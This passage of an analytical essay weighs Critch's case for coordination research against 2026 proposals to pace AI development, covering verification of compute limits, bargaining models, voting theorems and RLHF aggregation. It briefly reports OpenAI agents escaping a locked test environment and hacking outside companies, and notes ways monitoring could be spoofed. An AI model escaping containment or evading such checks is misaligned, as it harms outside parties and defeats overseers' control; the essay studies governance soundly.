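4. Events move too fast for human monitors, and only algorithms can keep watch over the combined behaviour of other algorithms. An "algorithmic society" needs an "algorithmic government".

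Somebody would then have to write down society's values precisely enough for a program to apply them. Critch thought that current law was much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively suggest, but that the computer scientists best prepared for the task worked in and around computational social choice. He opposed leaving the task to future AI systems, because people who haven't worked on the theory can't tell whether a system's answers are reasonable.

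He considered whether people might instead agree to slow the technology down while they adapted to it, but he doubted that existing legal norms were developed enough to manage the global economy in the meantime.

No committee can review decisions that take milliseconds, so some oversight has to be automatic, but it may not need new theory. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, under a rule that anyone can understand. Christiano raised a different doubt, arguing that if people lose track of a complicated world, one remedy is an AI system that understands it and faithfully represents their interests. Building such a system is a problem of single/single alignment. He also expected people with better advice to improve their laws as the laws came under strain.

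Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. To him, fitting into society meant that outsiders could see what the systems were doing and that it was beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing.

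### Paper trails and bad demands

One commenter had worked for a company that makes medical equipment, including diagnostic equipment containing AI algorithms. Such a company has to document every step of development and quality assurance. A regulator can audit the documents and keep the product off the market if the process isn't good enough. The commenter argued that governments need no technical innovation to impose the same duties on AI companies, and therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. The commenter gave a higher rank to work that has no low-tech substitute, such as corrigibility, which means getting AI systems to accept correction.

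Critch's own example supports this objection. He compared AI companies with drug companies, which must be certified before developing synthetic viruses, follow standard safety protocols, and admit outside auditors. None of these rules required new computer science. His case for accountability research was also partly cultural, since he hoped that researchers who came to distrust black-box products would also come to distrust black-box companies. This may happen, but it would be a slow way to get a law requiring audits.

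Still, the objection is strongest when a regulator has legal power over the company and can judge from the paperwork whether the product is safe. It is much weaker when one government wants to know what a laboratory in a rival country is doing.

Christiano preferred to improve institutions directly and doubted that this was a job for computer scientists. Another commenter replied that nobody could say in advance whether AI would require the same reforms as good government in general, and that experiments with learning agents might reveal a damaging kind of coordination that a specific regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out, but he wanted to know why Critch ranked such work so far above alignment even before considering how few people were doing it.

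A third objection was that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. An established industry may capture its regulator and get lenient rules for itself and strict ones for new competitors. People who know little about an activity may impose rules that eliminate its legitimate uses. The commenter accepted that AI companies should probably answer to more people, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but thought the structure of the oversight mattered more than the number of people.

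Critch defended the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a starting point. Once governments have begun regulating how companies use data, they can amend the rules without first debating whether to have any. But he agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. This qualifies his argument, because a published method makes bad demands feasible as well as good ones. For example, a device that shows inspectors what a data centre is computing could also show a government what its citizens are asking their AI systems.

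Another comment used Critch's argument to defend preference learning and robustness research, both of which he had ranked lowest, at 1 out of 10. Most governance demands are for companies to give their AI systems some property that is hard to define, such as fairness. To comply, a developer has to work out which behaviour counts, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. Preference learning and robustness research address these problems.

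One reader wanted more fully worked examples of future demands that only research could satisfy. In 2026, employees of the AI companies supplied one.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives and that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement asks for support for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

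This demand came from the companies' own staff, who asked for research because the means of meeting it didn't exist yet. In 2020, Critch had instead pictured outsiders making demands and companies replying that they were impossible to meet.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. The headline's dilemma has the same structure as the game between the Careful and Fast developers.

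On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one a company can take alone.

The two governments then set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They announced the deal in late September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' accounts of it. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI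 Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims, along with Bessent's warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Neither Sputnik nor Mint mentions a limit on AI development.

The parties to an agreement to slow down would have to set a limit, measure compliance, protect each other's secrets, respond to breaches, and decide who governs. They may lack the techniques for some of these tasks and the political will for others.

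### Agreeing on a limit

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called the term "pacing" vague and proposed a more definite version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, defences against new AI capabilities, or wider use of existing AI. Under this proposal, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

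Nobody knows yet where to set the thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But it calls the field's understanding of AI safety too underdeveloped for this, and instead uses a limit on the amount of computing in a training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note a related difficulty, which is that even if inspectors could establish that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, someone would still have to show that the number is related to the danger.

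So a technique is missing here, a way to measure how dangerous an AI system is, but alignment researchers and people who test models are the most likely to develop it. Until then, the parties could choose a crude limit and revise it later.

Lack of political will is the larger obstacle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a late 2026 report by the US government's international broadcaster, quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". Some American politicians disagree with him, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, but his administration conducts the talks with China.

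### Measuring compliance

Research is most clearly needed for verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct assessment, estimating the kinds of agreement that states could verify immediately and those they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
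| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

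A slowdown depends mostly on the fifth row. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many small data centres at little cost, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing could do. They consider one scheme workable even under these assumptions. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and analyse the results privately in a separate data centre, built for this purpose, that all parties have inspected and trust.

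This is possible because advanced AI needs specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and monitor. Algorithms and data sets are harder to track because a rival can copy them without leaving much trace.

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of AI chips really are as declared, and that nobody is using chips without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They consider six largely independent ways of doing this:

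- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Sensors could help inspectors check what a data centre has been running. Suppose it declares a hundred jobs. Inspectors pick a few at random, re-run parts of them on chips they trust, and check that the results match. They then compare the power the sensors recorded with what the hundred jobs should have needed. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of it, something else was probably running. But a cheat could design code and data to pass the partial re-run, or make the declared jobs appear to need more power than they do. According to Baker and colleagues, how to test against such spoofing and how to estimate a job's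 power needs reliably are unsolved research problems.

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, and interviews as relatively simple. How well these work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Methods based on chips and devices could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until engineers make substantial progress. Some existing chips may be so insecure that states would have to replace them.

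Even perfect monitoring of large data centres would miss some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines agreements that limit computing and also ban certain kinds of AI research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limit. Scher works at MIRI, which favours an international halt. He cites an estimate that developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

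Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban and says that some are not ready to use. Among the methods for finding secret projects, he gives the highest priority to two old ones, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. He also estimates, in an informal calculation he calls speculative, that making the research a crime would alone cut worldwide effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If that is roughly right, an ordinary criminal law would stop most of the research, and the new techniques would deal with the few people who still broke it.

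Automating research might also make that minority harder to find. Scher puts the number of people able to advance the frontier at thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to monitor. Once AI systems do most of the research, anyone with a copy of the right system can do it, and copies are much harder to detect than people. But governments can watch AI systems closely without raising the legal and moral objections that watching people does.

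### Protecting secrets

Inspectors who can tell exactly what a data centre is computing can also learn how to build the model it is training. If the data centre serves an army or an intelligence agency, they may learn much more. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. With existing methods, the least that satisfies the inspector may still be more than the other side can safely reveal, so negotiators may have no compromise that works for both.

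A technique could change this by giving the inspector the answer they need without revealing the data behind it. In the scheme with a jointly trusted data centre, a program examines the secret records and reports only whether they comply with the rules. Both sides can inspect the program and the building in advance, and neither sees the other's records. Scher describes a similar arrangement where an AI system reviews a company's code and reports only possible violations. The inspectors would have to establish that the system reviewed the right code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

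This step fits Critch's argument best. Two governments may both want an agreement but be unable to reach one, because no existing method lets them prove compliance without revealing secrets. Improving the institutions directly, as Christiano prefers, wouldn't supply that method.

Researchers can also work on this difficulty before anyone signs an agreement. IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry to build test hardware, run prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. It made this recommendation in August 2026, which suggests that much of the serious effort Harack and colleagues had called for a year earlier had yet to begin.

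### Responding to breaches

Detecting a breach is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how much time there would be. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and one of them is six months behind. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The longer the follower waits before secretly resuming development, the less time it then needs to reach the level at which the leader paused. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after 24 months.

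The less time remains, the more monitoring the parties need. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any given month. They have a 72 per cent chance of finding it over 12 months, but only a 47 per cent chance over six. To reach 72 per cent in six months, they would need a 19 per cent chance each month, which would take roughly twice as much monitoring.

Gan assumes that each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the example, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond falls to 6.89 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country.

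| Change to the example | How long the countries can sustain the pause |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both do matched safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest what a technique might be worth. Halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months, which is still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case. Politicians could also gain time through an agreement that limited new chips as well, because in the model the time to respond shrinks as both countries keep adding them. Chips are among the easier things to count, but it is unclear whether either country would accept such a limit.

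How a country responds to a breach depends on the law and on its willingness to act. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the START treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty had detailed verification rules, and it let a country withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If an AI agreement copied this clause, a country that discovered a breach in month 18 of Gan's example could spend almost all of its remaining time waiting to be allowed to restart. Lawyers can fix this without computer scientists by drafting a faster procedure for proven breaches.

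Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

### Deciding who governs

A pause in AI development needs somebody to employ the inspectors, interpret ambiguous findings and decide when the pause ends. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. In his later paper on verification, Scher leaves open how to design the inspecting body, which he says is primarily a political question.

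The choice is difficult because a body that can stop anyone from training a powerful AI system is itself very powerful. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any device that can shut chips down as well as monitor them. Cryptographers can make such a device require several keys, but they can't decide which governments should hold them or persuade the countries left out to accept the result.

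Computational social choice applies here because a governing body needs a voting rule, and researchers can work out which rules let one member block everything or reward members for misstating their preferences. But nothing in the record of 2026 suggests that the United States and China have failed to agree because they can't find a suitable voting rule, and they don't need one yet. According to VOA, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in writing.

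### Whether better verification would create the will

Missing techniques can weaken political will, because leaders may refuse a deal they couldn't verify. Baker and colleagues cite signs that American and Chinese lawmakers had both retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Reliable verification would ease that fear. Harack and colleagues give a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made more options realistic and helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

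This argument applies to leaders who would accept a limit if they could trust the other side to keep it. Trump's stated objection is to controlling the technology at all, which no inspection device would address. Gan's model also implies that better verification can make an agreement possible without ensuring one. Even when monitoring is cheap enough to sustain a pause, the two countries could still race, because neither gains by stopping alone.

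The best reason to do the research anyway is that political will can appear very quickly, while verification hardware takes years to design, make and install. Baker and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggest that a serious AI incident could have a similar effect. Five years of serious effort starting in mid-2025 would have lasted until mid-2030, but IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If governments wait until they want an agreement before funding the means to check it, they will probably get those means too late. Critch made the same argument in general terms when he compared a method ten years away with one a year away.

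But the researchers most needed for such an agreement are specialists in chip security, cryptography and data centre monitoring. Critch was right that a governance demand could arise before the techniques to meet it exist. This case gives little support to his further claim that computational social choice is the field to prepare, and Christiano's doubts about it still stand.

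## What social choice theory and mechanism design can guarantee

Any body that governs AI would have to turn its members' disagreements into decisions, and rivals who slow down would have to agree on who bears the losses. Social choice theory and mechanism design address these problems, and researchers in both fields have proved that no procedure can have certain combinations of desirable properties. A designer who knows these results can at least choose which property to give up.

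### Three groups and three release rules

Suppose an international body must choose one of three rules for releasing powerful AI models. Open lets developers publish their models freely. Staged requires developers to release each model first to a small set of testers, whom they choose themselves. Licence requires them to get a government's permission for each release. Three groups share the body's 100 votes.

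| Group | Votes | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-ups | 40 | Open, Staged, Licence |
| Large developers | 35 | Staged, Licence, Open |
| Civic groups | 25 | Licence, Open, Staged |

The civic groups put Staged last because it lets companies decide who gets early access. Each ranking is reasonable on its own, but together they produce a majority cycle, so whichever option the body chooses, a majority would prefer another. Open beats Staged by 65 votes to 35, Staged beats Licence by 75 to 25, and Licence beats Open by 60 to 40.

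The result then depends on procedure. If the body votes on two of the rules and puts the winner against the remaining one, whichever rule enters last wins, so the chair can pick the result by setting the order. If the body counts only first choices, Open wins with 40. Under the Borda count, which here gives a rule two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, Staged wins with 110 points, against 105 for Open and 85 for Licence.

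### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings completely escapes such trouble. His theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings of a finite number of voters into one group ranking of three or more options. He asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
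- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. A dictator here is one voter whose preference between any two options becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Majority voting on pairs fails the consistency condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose the large developers move Licence below Open, so their ranking becomes Staged, Open, Licence. Open rises to 140 points while Staged stays at 110, so Open wins, although nobody has changed how they rank Open against Staged.

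Most practical voting rules give up Arrow's independence condition. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow, for anyone who works with rankings and wants to avoid dictators, ruling cliques and vetoes. Giving up independence leaves many rules to choose from. The paper includes an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Groups can therefore make decisions despite Arrow's theorem, but whoever chooses the rule may also determine the winner in a close case.

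Another way to avoid a cycle is to ask questions on which people's rankings follow a simpler pattern. If the civic groups had ranked the rules Licence, Staged, Open, the rules would fit on a line from lenient to strict, with each of the three groups liking a rule less the further it lay from their favourite. Staged would then beat Open by 60 to 40 and Licence by 75 to 25, so there would be no cycle. A designer can't tell voters what to prefer, but can sometimes frame a choice as a number, such as months of testing, where this pattern is likely.

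### Voting dishonestly

Arrow took the voters' rankings as given, but voters may lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards lying. Their theorem covers rules that select a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

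Under the Borda count, the civic groups get Staged, which they like least. If they all falsely rank Open first and Licence second, Open, their real second choice, wins by 130 points to 110. To do this safely, they need to know roughly how everyone else will vote, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they would know this. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance of other people's votes might reduce the temptation to lie, but a designer often can't guarantee that ignorance.

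Designers can remove the incentive to vote strategically by narrowing the choice. With only two options, no voter gains by voting against the one she prefers in a majority vote. Taking the median also works if the decision is a number and everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose three groups want 3, 6 and 12 months of testing before a release. If the body uses the average, it gets 7 months, and the group that wants 12 can raise this to 11 by claiming to want 24. If the body uses the median, it gets 6 months with or without the exaggeration. The median result is probably the most useful positive one for the kind of agreement discussed in 2026, where much of the bargaining would be about thresholds. But all the parties must first agree to be bound by the median.

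### Two developers bargain over a delay

Voters in these theorems can't compensate each other. Parties to a bargain can, and a payment might persuade one developer to wait for another.

Suppose developer A is about to release a model. Delaying would cost A an amount c and benefit developer B by an amount v, perhaps because B could use the time to repair weaknesses that the model would expose. Only A knows c and only B knows v, and each knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A delay is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time. If A delayed exactly when it was worthwhile, the developers' combined gain would average 1/6 over all cases.

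Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that they can't arrange this. Their theorem assumes that both parties care only about their expected gain, that the two private figures are independent, and that each can take any value in a continuous range. The ranges must overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile. Under these conditions no procedure can achieve all of the following:

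- The deal happens whenever v exceeds c and never when c exceeds v.
- Each party does best by acting as the procedure intends, given that the other does too.
- Each party, knowing its own figure, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

A split-the-difference double auction shows where the loss comes from. A and B each secretly write down a price: A the least it will accept to delay, and B the most it will pay. If B's offer is at least as high as A's demand, A delays and B pays the midpoint. Neither has a good reason to be honest. If A raises its demand a little, it gains half of the increase when the deal still goes through, but the deal is slightly more likely to fail.

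The auction has an equilibrium in which each bid rises linearly with the bidder's true figure. A demands two thirds of c plus 1/4, and B offers two thirds of v plus 1/12. They reach a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.6, A demands 0.45, B offers about 0.48, and they settle on about 0.47. If c is 0.4 instead, A demands about 0.52 and the deal fails, although it would have produced a joint gain of 0.2.

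Deals therefore happen with probability 9/32, or 28 per cent, when they should happen half the time. The developers miss only the least valuable deals, so they still get an average gain of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84 per cent. For these uniform figures, no voluntary scheme without outside money does better on average. They can get the full gain only by dropping one of the theorem's conditions.

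| Scheme | What it requires | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed payment of 1/2, which either side may refuse | Consent | 75% |
| Split-the-difference auction | Consent, and both sides playing the linear equilibrium | 84% |
| B may buy the delay for exactly c | A credible audit of A's cost | 100% |
| When v exceeds c, B pays c and A receives v | An outsider who covers the difference, 1/6 on average | 100% |
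| Compulsory scheme whose payments reward honesty | Power to compel, or a binding contract signed before either side knows its figure | 100% |

### What credible information is worth

In this example, the best possible bargaining procedure gets about 9 percentage points more than a crude fixed price, and an audit of A's cost adds almost 16 more. The cost figure has to come from somebody B can trust, because A gains by exaggerating it. This is a reason to value verification and interpretability research above work on better auctions. Critch drew on theoretical work about agents that can inspect each other when he argued for interpretability.

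However, A may not want the audit. When B pays exactly c, B keeps the whole gain and A only breaks even, whereas in the auction each side expects a gain of 9/128. A would want something in return for agreeing to the audit. This would be easier to arrange before A knows whether its cost is high or low. A binding scheme agreed at that stage could also work without the audit.

The model's largest omission is enforcement. It assumes that A waits once B has paid. If A can take the money and carry on in secret, B has no reason to pay, and the number of deals falls to zero however good the auction is. B would need inspectors who could watch what A does during the delay, since an audit of A's costs wouldn't help. That is a much harder task than an audit, and Harack et al. and Baker et al. examined it.

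The model also includes only the two developers' interests. Suppose the delay is worth a further 0.5 to the public because it prevents accidents. The delay is then worthwhile unless c exceeds v by more than 0.5, so it should happen seven times out of eight, but the auction still produces it 28 per cent of the time because the public doesn't bid. Two developers could just as easily use an excellent mechanism to agree to skip a safety test that protects everyone else.

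Critch expected this kind of harm to be especially hard to prevent when several parties cause it together, because harm is easier to punish under the law when one party is responsible. He valued work that would help AI developers reach a shared understanding of how their systems should avoid such harm. A government could represent the public in the bargain or impose the delay itself, but much of the outcome would then depend on the government.

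The private figures are also unlikely to be independent in practice. A model that would be very profitable for A may be the one that B most wants to hold back. The 84 per cent figure is exact for the mathematical model but only a rough guide to what real companies would lose.

### A voting rule inside chatbots

Alignment researchers face the same questions when they train a chatbot on the judgments of many people. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which applies preference learning to chatbots. All the leading labs use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Developers train a program called a reward model to score answers so that the scores predict which of two answers people will choose. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score well.

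When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their judgments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard training method combines them by Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer its own score.

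In outline, the proof is that training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted rate of winning comparisons equals its actual rate. A higher score means a higher predicted rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to a 1929 paper on tournament results by Ernst Zermelo. If the 100 voters in the earlier example compared the three release rules as if they were chatbot answers, the reward model would score Staged highest, although 65 of the voters prefer Open to Staged.

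Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students with low incomes. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and 20 per cent gain 20 units. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but they prefer answers without the information in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

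Disagreement is harmless if people's judgments differ only through random variation that affects every answer alike, because the Borda count then orders the answers by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much someone cares. The people who supply comparisons may also gain by lying, like other voters under the Borda count.

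They also showed that combining judgments badly can make a model less safe. They used a public data set in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and tested whether reward models preferred a safe answer or a harmful one obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, but was useless at judging helpfulness. A model trained on all the data preferred it 25.1 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 13.4 per cent, with little loss in helpfulness, when they trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. These were small experiments on reward models in 2023, and companies have had time to add other defences, but the results suggest that a method for handling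 disagreement can also be a safety technique.

### The argument for choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should deliberately decide whose feedback counts, what form it takes and how to combine it, rather than leave aggregation as a side effect of training. They expect that using social choice theory to make these decisions would produce systems that are fairer, make fewer mistakes because more kinds of people have checked them, and are more widely accepted. For example, they propose that a jury rank several answers to each prompt and that an explicit voting rule combine those rankings into one for training. They treat this as a research agenda and say that the field still has significant work to do. The next section covers some public procedures that institutions have since tried for setting AI rules.

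One of their concerns is near-duplicates, which voting theorists call clones. Suppose somebody adds a second version of Open to the ballot, differing only in its paperwork, and every voter ranks it just below the original. Borda points now run from three to zero. The original Open wins with 205 points to Staged's 145, whereas Staged won without the duplicate. This problem is realistic for chatbots because a language model can produce any number of paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward learning has this weakness, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. The remedy requires someone to judge how similarity between answers should be defined.

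Halpern and colleagues show that a reward model can rank one answer above another even when every person prefers the second. A real reward model has to judge answers it has never seen, so it can't give every answer an independent score. If it calculates scores from a fixed list of features instead, it may get a unanimous preference wrong to fit the rest of the data. Every standard voting rule avoids this failure. The proof constructs a case where the failure happens, but doesn't show how often it happens in commercial systems.

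### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent work measures how much benefit people can lose because comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another. The usual metric is distortion, which is the best average benefit that one fixed policy could give divided by the average benefit people actually get. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people get half of what was possible.

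Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025 that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below a certain limit. If people value answers between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably they choose the answer they value more, that limit is β/2 × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1). With β at 1, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and the limit is about 1.08. With β at 5, they pick it more than 99 per cent of the time, and the limit rises to about 2.5. More consistent choices give a weaker guarantee because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes help show how much they care.

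Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward learning can do about twice as badly as this limit, or worse, when β is large. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in a comparison, without using scores. For the three release rules, that mix is Open 50 per cent of the time, Licence 30 per cent and Staged 20 per cent. Few governments would choose a law at random, but a chatbot answers the same question many times and can easily vary its answers.

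Asking people for slightly more information also helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough, under some conditions, to identify the kinds of preferences in the population. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as avoiding answers that one group hates. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses a learning method in which people gain little by lying when they supply comparisons, because the method takes a median of several estimates.

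A chatbot can serve users well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to every group on a list at once by letting a chatbot answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. This is easy if the groups don't overlap, but with ten overlapping groups, training separately for each combination could mean more than a thousand problems, each with very little data. Their algorithm instead trains one policy for everyone. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

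One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so that group got about 93 per cent of the benefit of its best fixed choice instead of 78 per cent. The other test used ratings a language model generated. Neither test involved people who disagree about anything important, and the mathematical guarantee assumes that everyone chooses according to the same simple model of noisy comparison.

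### Whether the two kinds of research are still distinct

The overlap undermines Critch's decision to rank computational social choice far above preference learning, since anyone who learns preferences from a crowd is applying a voting rule, knowingly or not. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* includes a theorem showing that if people's preferences depend linearly on the features of the options, alignment is a case of linear social choice, an existing branch of the theory. A proof about aggregation may contribute to both fields.

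Critch ranked preference learning so low mainly because he thought that companies would use it mostly to model their customers well enough to sell them things, and that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time for treaties. If he is right, the same objections apply to much of the new social choice work, because a chatbot that pleases every group of users is a better product and its developer can release it sooner.

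Halpern and colleagues distinguish "social choice for AI", which covers nearly all the theorems above, from "AI for social choice", where AI systems help people deliberate and decide. Only the second aims directly at coordination among people. A company that adopts a fairer rule for combining its annotators' judgments still chooses both the annotators and the rule, and it has made no commitment to its competitors. In the delay example, A could train its reward model on perfectly aggregated preferences and still tell B that its costs are higher than they are.

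A chatbot can avoid the need for a collective decision by personalising its answers. Suppose half of its users value only one answer and half value only another. A fixed policy gives them, on average, half of what they could have, while a personalised one gives everyone what they want. But a release rule or a limit on training has to be the same for everyone, so personalising doesn't help there. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that if different groups each get their own AI system, the systems may come into conflict.

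So someone trained in social choice can do useful alignment research, and some of it will also serve as coordination research. To count a result as coordination research, one would want to know which people or institutions could use it to reach or keep an agreement that they otherwise couldn't. Nobody has yet named such people or institutions for most of the theorems about chatbots.

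## Technical designs that institutions have adopted

Hospitals, towns and a social network have adopted technical designs for group decisions. Their experience gives some idea of how often technical work changes what institutions do, how long the change takes and what else it requires.

### Kidney exchange

A patient with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs swap donors, or three or more pairs swap in a circle. Hospitals enter medical data about each pair into a database, a computer works out which donors could give to which patients, and an algorithm picks the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants. Surgeons normally carry out all the operations in a swap at the same time, because a donor whose own relative already had a new kidney could back out, and nobody can legally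 force a person to donate.

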